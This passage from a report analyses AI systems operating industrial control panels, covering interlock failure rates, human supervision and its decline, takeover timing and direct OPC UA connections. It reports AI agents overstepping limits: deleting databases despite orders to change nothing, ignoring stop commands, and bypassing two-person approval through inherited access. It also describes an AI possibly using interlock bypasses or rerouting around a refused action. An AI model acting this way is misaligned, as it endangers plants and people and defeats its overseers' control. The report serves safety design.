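A fault leads to an accident if the next demand comes before the yearly test finds it. With one demand every ten years, the test nearly always comes first. With 100 a year, the next demand comes after less than four days on average, so nearly every failure already ends in an accident, which is why the rate levels off. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, a chip maker's guide to these calculations, describes the same ceiling. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the standard's division into low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary", and the table shows a gradual change with no jump at one demand a year.

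Although 0.01 is much less than 0.5, it is still about twenty times the original accident rate. The plant has become more dangerous only because a different operator makes more mistakes, not because anyone has altered or neglected the interlock.

The ceiling holds only if people recognise the first accident and stop. If they keep operating with a broken interlock, it will fail on about 50 demands before the next test. If that happens once a century, the average is 0.5 failed demands a year, the same figure that the multiplication gave. In Tyler, engineers could not find the fault after the first overdose. The hospital put the machine back into service, and the second overdose came four days later.

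#### Keeping the number of demands down

exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from a safety consultancy, points out that process plants have no means of validating the assumed number of demands before operation begins. An AI operator makes that number even harder to predict. Suppose it carries out 50 operations a day, or about 18,000 a year. It would cause 100 demands a year if only 1 in about 180 operations would do harm without the interlock. To stay at one demand a year, it could make such a mistake only once in about 18,000 operations. None of the accuracy figures for reading gauges or finding buttons comes close to that, although many mistakes would not be dangerous.

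The control system can record each dangerous command that an interlock stops, and the owner can take the AI out of service if the count exceeds the number the engineers assumed. The blocked commands also show which mistakes the AI tends to make. A count of zero in the first weeks proves little, because an AI that issues one dangerous command a year would usually have a count of zero then too.

Testing an interlock more often helps less when demands are frequent. At 100 demands a year, changing from yearly to monthly tests would lower the accident rate only from 0.0099 to 0.0088 a year, because a dangerous command would still usually come before a test found the failure. A daily automatic test would lower it to about 0.0013. At 0.1 demands a year, changing from yearly to monthly tests would make accidents about twelve times rarer.

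A second independent layer of protection helps more. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and a research institute, explain in a note on IEC 61511 that engineers can treat the failure of a frequently used protective function as the event that calls on the next layer. If the first function fails 0.01 times a year and the next has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, the accident rate is about 0.00005 a year. This again requires staff to investigate as soon as the second layer acts. If they only reset it, the AI's actions will soon call on it again.

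These calculations cover only parts that break at random. They leave out design errors such as the Therac-25's saturated dose sensors, which would have failed in every overdose of that kind. Leveson rejects such calculations altogether for systems that contain software. She writes that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a calculated probability to argue that the accident could not happen. Her objection is a good reason not to trust the 0.01 or the 0.005 as a prediction. The comparison between operators is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an exact failure rate. An operator that gives dangerous commands more often leaves less time to find a broken interlock before it is needed.

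### The PUR-1 reactor experiment

In July 2026, researchers reported that software in Idaho had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small nuclear research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, without anyone on site moving a control rod. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team began with a conventional automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on a simulation of the reactor. The system held the power steady and smoothed out small fluctuations. Chris Ritter of the laboratory said that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment."

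*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Purdue keeps research software separate from its reactor's controls. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, so the software cannot send commands back through it to the three regular control rods. The software's commands go to a separate controller, which moves an additional rod containing indium foil, which affects the neutrons in the core. This rod can change the reactor's power only slightly.

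The reactor's instruments detect any change that the extra rod causes, so the safety systems can respond to it like any other disturbance. The software also limits power and how fast it may change, but those limits are part of the software itself. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes another filter in a related project on semi-autonomous control. Fixed rules first narrow the list of possible actions. The software then forecasts the result of each remaining action, discards any that would break a safety limit, and chooses the highest-scoring action left.

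PUR-1 is a good model of how to divide authority, because even a badly wrong command can move only a weak rod. A plant could likewise let an AI operator adjust a small bypass valve but not the main valve. The experiment is weaker evidence about AI operators in general, because the software had one narrow task and did not read a panel or press buttons, and the reactor's low power makes mistakes easier to tolerate. Idaho National Laboratory also does not report how often the safety systems had to act, so the experiment does not show how often such software would trigger them.

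### Simulating an action before it reaches the plant

An AI operator would cause fewer demands if other software tested its commands first. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a system that does this when a plant develops a fault:

1. Conventional software detects the fault and describes it to a language model.
2. The model looks up the plant's equipment and permitted states in a database, plans a recovery and turns the plan into commands.
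3. A simulation of the plant, including the fault, carries out the commands.
4. Software with fixed rules checks the result against the interlocks, the operating limits and the time allowed for recovery.
5. If the result fails the check, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it finds no acceptable plan in time, control passes to the plant's safety system.

Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on two simulated plants. On a set of four mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. On a chemical reactor, where the model had to choose new targets for temperature, level and inflow, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Reactor runs also counted as failed when the fallback had to take over, so a failed run was not necessarily an accident.

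The check can reject a bad plan, but it can't ensure that a weak model will produce a good one. On the mixing tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed, but it sometimes switched on extra ones. When the main pump was worn, it kept turning that pump on against the plan, and 71 of its 184 activations in this scenario were wrong. Telling it the reason for a rejection fixed fewer than half of the runs that needed correcting. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, feedback fixed none of GPT-4o-mini's failed first attempts, while GPT-4.1-mini eventually found a safe answer every time.

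What a system does when its attempts run out matters as much as the check itself. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which a safety system shuts the plant down or calls for manual intervention. But after the last failed attempt, the algorithm printed in the paper sends the rejected action to the plant under the label "Force execution". This did no harm in a simulation, but on real equipment the check would delay a rejected action without preventing it. A buyer of such a system should test it by deliberately making it run out of attempts.

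Both studies also had an advantage unavailable in a real plant, because their "plant" was itself a simulation. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an accurate model of the plant and can only test a command against faults that someone has modelled in advance. If a real valve leaks and the simulated one does not, the check may approve a command that overflows a tank. Recovery also took about half a minute to a minute on average, so an approved command may be out of date by the time it reaches the plant.

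The levelling-off of the accident rate also limits what such a check can achieve. Suppose an AI operator would cause 100 demands a year and the simulation catches 90 percent of them. The remaining 10 still lead to 0.0090 accidents a year, compared with 0.0099 without the simulation, because a demand is still likely to occur long before the yearly test would reveal a broken interlock. To match the human operators' rate of 0.0005, the simulation would have to catch 99.9 percent of the demands. A simulation that catches most mistakes is still useful because it avoids interruptions to work, as well as damage that no interlock prevents, but it adds little protection against a failed interlock until it catches nearly all of them.

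### Harm that interlocks let through

#### Actions within the permitted limits

An interlock compares a few measurements with fixed limits, so it cannot detect a command that is wrong in a way those measurements don't show. It will let an AI operator pump the wrong chemical into a tank that has room for it, or drain a tank that staff still need. Interlocks would also have let the Therac-20 give a correctly measured dose to the wrong patient. The ranking of actions in NRT-Bench had the same gap, because simulated crews lost safety functions without breaking its rules.

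Damage can also build up slowly while conditions stay below an interlock's limit. If an interlock cuts off a heater at 90°C, an AI operator that keeps the water at 88°C for a month will never trigger it, even if the seals were made for 70°C. Engineers can add limits on duration, on the number of starts per hour or on the total amount of a chemical. Each new limit covers one more anticipated kind of mistake, but it may also block an unusual but correct action in an emergency.

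#### Bypass switches within reach

Many protective functions have a bypass so that technicians can test them without shutting down the plant. The bypass may be a checkbox on a screen, or a switch or removable link on a cabinet, like the link plates that the humanoid robot in the Chinese substation can reportedly operate. If an interlock stops an AI operator from starting a pump, the AI may find the bypass in the manual and treat it as the next step. It could do this without intending any harm, because the manual presents the bypass as a normal function.

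A written instruction not to touch an interlock's bypass is weak protection, because it depends on the same model whose mistakes the interlock is meant to stop. The bypass should require a physical key that only people carry, or a separate login that the agent does not have. It should also end automatically after a set time, and the panel should show whenever it is active. Leveson writes that several newer systems she reviewed had unsafe interface features, including one that let operators turn off alarms without any sign that they were off. If a technician forgot to remove a bypass that the panel did not show, an AI operator that started work afterward would have no way to know that its protection was missing.

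#### The same mistake in many places

A hundred AI operators that run the same model with the same instructions might all make the same mistake on the same night, for example after an update that changes how they read a label. This rarely happens with human operators. The best model in Kelly and colleagues' tests mostly repeated its mistakes when it saw the same question again, which supports this concern. The model would see different pictures at different sites, which should make its mistakes less alike, but identical cabinets and labels would remove much of that variety.

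Suppose that 200 sites each have an interlock with a PFD of 0.005, and that one faulty update makes every AI operator send the same dangerous command. Even if the interlocks fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does not work is:

1 − 0.995^200 = 63 percent

Each site's safety calculation would still show a risk of only half a percent for that command. The calculation also treats the sites as separate. If the 200 AI operators control breakers on one power grid, each may switch off a line that is safe to switch off alone, but together they could cause a blackout. No local interlock would stop them, because each measures only its own equipment.

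Owners can reduce this risk by updating a few sites first and waiting before updating the rest. They can also use software that does not depend on the AI to limit how many sites may carry out the same kind of operation at once. Running different models at different sites would help if the models make different mistakes, though each model then needs its own tests.

Sites also have to tell one another about accidents and blocked commands. After the first overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, AECL wrote to the staff that it knew of no similar injuries to other patients, although a patient in Georgia had already sued the company over one. The staff concluded that the cause was unknown and kept using the machine, which overdosed another patient a year later.

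## Human supervision of an AI operator

An interlock does not stop an AI operator from draining the wrong tank if every measurement stays within its limits. Plant owners usually rely on a human supervisor to catch such mistakes. The supervisor may approve the AI's actions, watch it work, take over when it fails or check its records afterwards. People often do these jobs badly, even though each looks easier than operating the panel. A more reliable AI can make their supervision worse.

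### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating a plant can make the remaining human work harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
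2. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set the process swinging around its target.
3. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn it by seeing the results of their own actions.
4. A good decision requires a current picture of the process, including what it is likely to do next. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to build up this picture.
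5. Nobody can keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the watching, and someone still has to notice if the alarms fail.
6. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

The plant keeps a person for the cases the machine cannot handle, but automation deprives that person of the practice and up-to-date knowledge of the plant needed to handle them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. She also doubted the usual remedy for inattention, making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

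Some of these premises are better supported than others. The half-hour limit comes from experiments on attention, while the quarter to half an hour describes what operators did before a shift and is not a measured minimum. Bainbridge also noted, as an exception, that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. An AI operator that often needs help would therefore keep its supervisor in practice, but the supervisor would lose that practice as the AI improved.

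### When the AI and the supervisor share a panel

Bainbridge wrote about automation built into the plant, which can make decisions faster than anyone can check them. An AI operator at a human panel is easier to follow because it presses one control at a time, often with several seconds between presses, and can state its reasons in words. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for computers whose decisions a person has to check. However, the AI's stated reasons may not be what led to its action.

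An AI operator's failures are harder to anticipate than those of a conventional controller. The controller follows fixed rules, so human operators can learn which conditions it handles badly. An AI operator may read a gauge correctly a hundred times and then read the wrong scale when nothing unusual is happening. The supervisor therefore has to stay attentive during routine operation as well as during start-ups and faults.

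A supervisor who relies on the same panel as the AI is also exposed to the panel's faults. The supervisor can catch a gauge that the AI misread, but a light that shows the command sent to a valve, rather than the valve's position, can mislead them both.

### Four ways to supervise

Supervision can begin before the AI does anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance and planned work jointly with the agent, in addition to watching it live and reviewing the results. Once an AI operator is working at a panel, the owner can choose among four arrangements:

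| Form of supervision | What the supervisor must see | Time to decide | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The action's effect, the mode and the readings behind it | As long as the process can wait | Approving becomes a habit |
| Approve only serious actions | The same, and why the action counts as serious | As long as the process can wait | A dangerous action gets a low rating and goes ahead unseen |
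| Watch, with power to stop | The live panel and the AI's next step | From the first visible sign until the damage is done | Attention drifts, or the AI is too fast |
| Review afterwards | A full record of images, actions and results | Hours or days | The damage has already happened |

An owner can combine different forms of oversight. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly assigning one to each kind of action, using a preview or approval for actions with serious consequences. At a plant, reading a trend chart might need only a later review, while opening a drain valve would need approval.

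An approval request is useful only if it describes what the action will do. A supervisor can learn almost nothing from "Click at (812, 440)." A better request would be "Close valve 12. This stops cooling water to pump 3, which is running." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage involving AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

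Approval also takes time, so an approved action can be out of date before the AI carries it out. The AI has to check the panel again after approval and ask again if the relevant conditions have changed.

### How carefully people approve

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

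The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people in charge of real equipment might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

The testers would also have added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5 percent. A plant that puts a person behind an automatic check should not assume that the person will catch 13.6 percent of what gets through, because dangerous commands that software misses may also look harmless to people.

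Asking for approval less often did not help in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

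| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approve what a model passes on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Follow one's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan does not establish why they approved more than the others did. On a control panel, then, a rule such as "never open the drain valve while the pump is running" protects the plant only if someone commits to it beforehand.

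Participants caught far more problems in this experiment than in Anthropic's. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that more than a third of the actions here were wrong, whereas testers in Anthropic's coding experiment saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones. Supervising a competent AI operator would be more like the coding experiment, because wrong actions would be rare.

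Other studies of software work also suggest that scrutiny declines with routine. Among reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) whose approval rate for AI-written code changed meaningfully, 65 percent became more approving and looked at the code less closely. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blamed weaker scrutiny on time pressure, fatigue and too much information. Supervisors may not notice the change in themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, lapses in oversight often happened without the person's awareness.

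*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a supervisor refuses to let it open valve 12, an AI operator may try to drain the same tank through valve 14. A refusal should therefore apply to the effect of the action, and software should hold any other action with the same effect until the supervisor approves or refuses it.

A plant could make better use of its supervisors by having them approve a whole procedure before it starts, then stopping the AI at a few points where a mistake would be irreversible. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may concern taste rather than danger, but they at least show that people read them.

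The owner can also measure how well approval works by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the supervisor should refuse. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it, so too many tests would be counterproductive.

### Stopping the AI and taking over

A supervisor who notices a problem may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to prevent its effect. The AI was highly autonomous in 54 of these. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

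In another 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed. A director at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly ordered it to stop, using her phone. She had to end the program at her computer, and by then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. An order typed to an AI operator goes to the same model that is making the mistake, so the supervisor also needs a stop control that works regardless of what the model does, like an emergency stop button.

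Wang and colleagues found few controls between letting an agent carry out the whole task and switching it off. At a panel, either extreme can do damage, because switching the AI off while a tank is filling may leave the inlet open. Useful controls in between would include:

- Finish the current step, bring the process to a safe point and wait.
- Keep reading the panel and reporting, but press nothing.
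- Continue, but only with one pump or within a narrower range of settings.
- Ask for approval before every remaining step of this job.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not touch pump 2". One coding agent deleted a company's database despite an explicit order to change nothing.

The incident counts do not show how often agents fail, because they come from public reports, which favour dramatic cases, and because almost two-thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots. The collection mainly covers software and has little information about physical damage by robots. It does include a fatal crash in 2016 that fits Bainbridge's account of human monitoring. The driver had used Tesla's Autopilot for months. On his last trip it was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on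 the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

#### How long a takeover takes

A takeover can prevent harm only if the supervisor finishes it in time:

time needed = noticing + reaching the controls + understanding + acting

Suppose an AI operator stops responding while filling a tank that will overflow in four minutes. A remote supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice, a minute to connect, five minutes to understand the situation and 30 seconds to close the inlet. This takes seven minutes in total, so the tank overflows. A supervisor who has practised closing the inlet before investigating would close it in two minutes.

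These figures are illustrative, and understanding is the hardest part to estimate. The preparation time Bainbridge described applied to calm shift changes. In an emergency, a person may act sooner but with a poorer understanding of the plant's state. Owners should therefore time takeovers in unannounced drills that start while the supervisor is busy with something else.

Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a process fails. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it fails somewhat faster, a thoroughly practised response can give them more time. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

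Sharing one supervisor among many AI operators makes timely takeovers less likely. Suppose that one person supervises 20 of them, each needs help once in an eight-hour shift at a random time, and each takeover occupies the person for 20 minutes. The chance that at least one of the other 19 calls during a given takeover is:

1 − e^(−19 × 20/480) = 55 percent

A fault that affects several sites at once, such as a bad software update, would make calls for a supervisor arrive at the same time. The owner would then need more supervisors or a way to keep every waiting machine safe without one.

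### OS-Kairos: asking for help when unsure

An AI that recognised its own doubtful steps could spare its supervisor most routine requests. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for phone apps to do this. At each step, the agent proposes an action and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. If the score is below a set threshold, it asks for help. Otherwise, it acts.

The training data came from a smaller agent attempting tasks on real phones while GPT-4o, assisted by software that read the screen layout, proposed its own action and scored the agent's. The smaller agent then learned to predict the score together with the action. With help available, the trained agent completed 88.2 percent of the tasks in the study's own test set, compared with 14.3 percent for the original agent working alone. GPT-4o completed 46.6 percent when it was only instructed to ask when unsure,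 so training the agent to judge its confidence seems to have worked better than instruction alone.

A smaller test on 50 real phone tasks shows how much depends on the helper:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by GPT-4o | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by a person | 70% |

Even with a person's help, the agent failed 15 of the 50 tasks. The helper in such a test is also likely to be more attentive than a supervisor at the end of a night shift. The models are now old, and the test used phone apps rather than machine panels, so its design matters more than its percentages.

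An AI operator should ask for help when either its confidence is low or the possible damage is high. Low confidence can't be the only trigger because an AI can be confident and wrong, as many models were when they gave values for unreadable gauges. The acceptable chance of error also depends on the consequences. An AI may be 99 percent sure it has found the right drain valve, but a 1 percent chance of error is too high if the tank holds a toxic chemical.

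### NuHF-Claw: limiting the AI to advice

Another approach leaves the controls to people and restricts the AI's advice. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, designed such a system for nuclear control rooms in which operators work through screens. It has four main parts:

1. One part reads the written procedure and maps each step to the screens and buttons needed to carry it out.
2. A simulated operator, based on a psychological model of memory, attention and movement, predicts how long a person will need and where they may get confused.
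3. A language model estimates the chance of human error under the present conditions.
4. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the system can only suggest actions and explain the risks, and a person has to approve each action.

The time prediction allows for differences between people by treating the time needed as a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. Its spread parameter is 0.28. If a typical operator needs 60 seconds and the plant allows 90, the chance of running out of time is about 7 percent. With 120 seconds, it falls below 1 percent. An owner could also use a calculation like this to check whether a planned takeover leaves enough time.

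Xiao and colleagues tried the system on reactor shutdown procedures in a full simulator. They report recruiting three graduate students, though they later refer to six participants. The predicted times closely matched the recorded ones. The system also identified one route through the screens that took 11 interactions in a row. They did not measure whether the gate prevented errors.

The gate requires human approval when it predicts that the operator is overloaded, which is when that person is least able to check a suggestion. For some actions, it would be better to bring in a second person or put the plant into a safe state. The risk estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, so it could be out of date in a fast-moving fault.

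### The December 2025 guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary joint advice on 3 December 2025 about AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

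For AI that does take part in control, the agencies recommend:

- Limiting active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.
- Setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.
- Preserving manual skills, and planning in advance how to bypass or replace the AI.

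Models have since become much better at reading instruments, which weakens a general claim that AI is too unreliable to operate a panel but does not overturn the judgement about safety decisions. The best model in the November 2026 exam of easy questions still got 2.2 percent wrong, more than four times the 0.5 percent chance of failure in the earlier interlock example. This comparison is rough because answering exam questions differs from handling a plant emergency. Google DeepMind also still advises against using its robotics models for safety-critical work.

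Newer evidence weakens the case for relying on a person in the loop. If people approve most dangerous commands after a few dozen routine ones, an approval button alone adds little safety. This evidence has less bearing on the recommendations on independent evidence, manual skills and a return to conventional control, because they do not depend on someone noticing one bad request among hundreds. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A sensible division of work would let an AI operator carry out routine steps, while fixed procedures, interlocks and trained people control any bypass of a protection or restart after an emergency stop.

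### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

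As adopted, the Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in its annex, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, apply from 2 August 2026. Its rules for AI that serves as a safety component of products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so owners should check the current consolidated text.

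The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at all times. These duties fall mainly on manufacturers. An owner who puts a robot in front of an old press may create a danger that the press's manufacturer never assessed, even though the press itself is unchanged. Whether this counts as a substantial modification, which would give the owner a manufacturer's duties, probably depends on the installation.

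### Handing over control

Two operators can make a mistake together even if each acts correctly. Suppose the warm-water pump is in automatic mode with a target of 60°C, and a technician and an AI operator both want 65°C. If each presses "up" five times, the target becomes 70°C. If they each press a button that toggles the pump on and off, the second press cancels the first. Each may also mistake the other's action for the machine's response, which makes verification unreliable.

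On a shared computer, a person may open a settings window while an agent is typing, and the rest of the agent's keystrokes may go to that window. At a physical panel, the robot's arm could also hit the person. A panel should therefore have only one operator at a time, although anyone should be able to stop the machine.

People nearby have to be able to see who is operating the panel. The crew of the USS John S. McCain lost track of which station had control of the steering. Bainbridge wrote that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team with unclear responsibilities. A switch marked "person" and "AI" could show who is in control if it blocked commands from the other. A panel cannot distinguish a robot's finger from a person's, so to block a robot, the switch would have to move its arm away from the panel and keep it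 there.

The AI also needs its own login. CISA advises that logs distinguish the AI from users and other machines. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If an AI operator used a technician's login at a plant, it could likewise count as one of the two people who must approve an action.

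A person should be able to take control from the AI at any moment without its agreement, but the AI should take control only when a person hands it over. If the AI asks for help and nobody answers, it should keep control long enough to bring the process to the safe state set out in the procedure, because letting go immediately would leave the machine with no operator.

In a planned handover, the outgoing operator should tell the incoming one:

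- The goal of the job and the last step completed.
- The current mode, and every setting changed since the start.
- Effects still on their way, such as water that will keep warming for 20 minutes.
- Active alarms, doubtful readings and any protection that is switched off.
- The next deadline, and what to do if it passes.

A person who takes over from the AI can easily overlook the delayed effects of its earlier actions. For example, if the AI turned up a heater ten minutes earlier, the person may see the temperature rising, suspect a fault and turn the heater down too far.

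The incoming operator should compare the AI's account with the panel before accepting control, since an AI that has misread a gauge will pass on the wrong value. When the AI resumes control, it should start from a new image of the panel and treat its earlier notes as out of date.

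## Keeping the human panel or giving the AI its own connection

Many of an AI operator's errors arise because it uses equipment designed for people. An owner can let the AI use the existing panel, have engineers adapt the panel for it, or let it exchange data directly with the controller. The owner can also combine these options, for example by sending readings to the AI over a cable while a robot presses the buttons.

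Altering a panel can be cheap. Engineers can print the unit on every gauge, show the mode in words and mount a fixed camera. These changes also help people, or at least do not hinder them. Adding printed codes beside the controls is riskier. A camera can read the codes reliably, but people cannot, so a code stuck beside the wrong button would mislead the robot without anyone noticing.

### Machine commands over OPC UA

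OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices from different makers. A server, often on the machine's controller, publishes a list of variables such as "temperature". Other software can read each variable and, if it has permission, write a new value to it.

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, used this standard to let people control a machine by talking or typing to a language model. It works in four steps:

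1. The model receives the request, together with a list of the machine's variables that gives each one's name, address and data type.
2. It chooses one of three tools. "Read" fetches a value, "write" replaces it, and "adjust" changes it by an amount or a percentage.
3. Ordinary code connects to the server, does any arithmetic and carries out the command.
4. The model receives the result and either uses another tool or replies to the person.

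An AI with its own connection can't misread a gauge or miss a button. In a test with typed requests, models controlled a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields on a Siemens controller. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 of 50 commands correctly, GPT-5 mini carried out 49, and two open-weight models carried out 45 each.

Nine of the 15 failures involved a lost minus sign. Told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10. In three, the model repeated a step it had already completed, which in one case raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. In another, GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation instead of acting, which might have been the best response at a real machine.

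Most of these errors came from relative changes. A command that sets the speed to 80 has no minus sign for the model to drop, and sending it twice does no extra harm. But people often ask for "20 percent faster", and the "adjust" tool exists so that the model doesn't have to calculate the new value. In a safer version, ordinary software would calculate that value and show it beside the old one before sending it.

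Hofmann and colleagues then connected a smaller model, with speech recognition, to a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire. The model could start coating at a higher speed on a spoken request, but the researchers give no error rate for this machine.

Commercial versions are appearing. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces an interface that connects AI agents to OPC UA data. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, is adapting its machine descriptions for such agents. Holger Kenn, who leads its AI working group, said the agents need "correctness and reliability as good or better than existing engineering approaches". A success rate of 96 to 98 percent falls far short of this requirement when nobody checks the commands.

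### How much the interface matters

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) changed only the interface and kept the task, agent and grading fixed. They ran the tasks on older and newer releases of six desktop programs, whose makers had changed the available commands over the years. Across 255 tasks, both models tested did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. On the mapping program QGIS, one model's success rate rose from 41 to 69 percent and the other's from 33 to 65 percent.

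The newer releases often had clearer descriptions, or commands closer to what the user wanted. In one QGIS task, the agent had to build eleven value ranges by hand in the old release, while the new release needed only a single command. The agent failed after 33 turns with the old release and succeeded in 11 turns with the new one.

Wu and colleagues also generated new sets of commands designed for agents. On 368 tasks in eight programs, these commands raised one model's success rate from 68.5 to 72.3 percent, and adding commands for goals that often recurred raised it to 74.5 percent. But on two of the programs, the agent did better with the original commands.

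When the researchers told the agent not to use commands that read the current state, its success rate fell from 72.3 to 60.3 percent. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. It rotated the chair 180 degrees without first checking the chair's direction, and it received a success message even though the chair ended up facing the wrong way. The agent could also change some QGIS settings by command but had no command to read them back. Engineers who let an AI write to a machine's variables should therefore also give it a way to read the result.

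The scoring behind these success rates is lenient for a plant, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. The study shows that the design of a direct connection matters, but it doesn't show that a direct connection works better than a panel, because all the agents used program commands and none used a screen.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 440 desktop tasks. The best agent working through the screen completed 59.1 percent of them, and the best agent working through commands 48.2 percent. The gap was larger when GPT-5.4 was used for both, with 59.1 percent completed through the screen and 24.3 percent through commands. But the best command agent was faster, taking about 3 minutes per task against 7.6 for the best screen agent.

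Missing or faulty commands caused 94 percent of the sampled failures of the best command agent. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands, its success rate rose to 69.3 percent. This is an upper limit because they used the grading checks to find what was missing. In a plant, an incomplete connection can be worse than the panel. Engineers building a new connection may overlook controls the job needs, while a panel that people use every day probably has them all.

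### Testing the case for a direct connection

#### Exact values

A value sent over OPC UA is a number with a status and a time stamp, so glare and worn tick marks cannot affect it. But it can still come from a stuck sensor or lack a unit. The variables in Hofmann and colleagues' test had a name, an address and a data type, but no unit.

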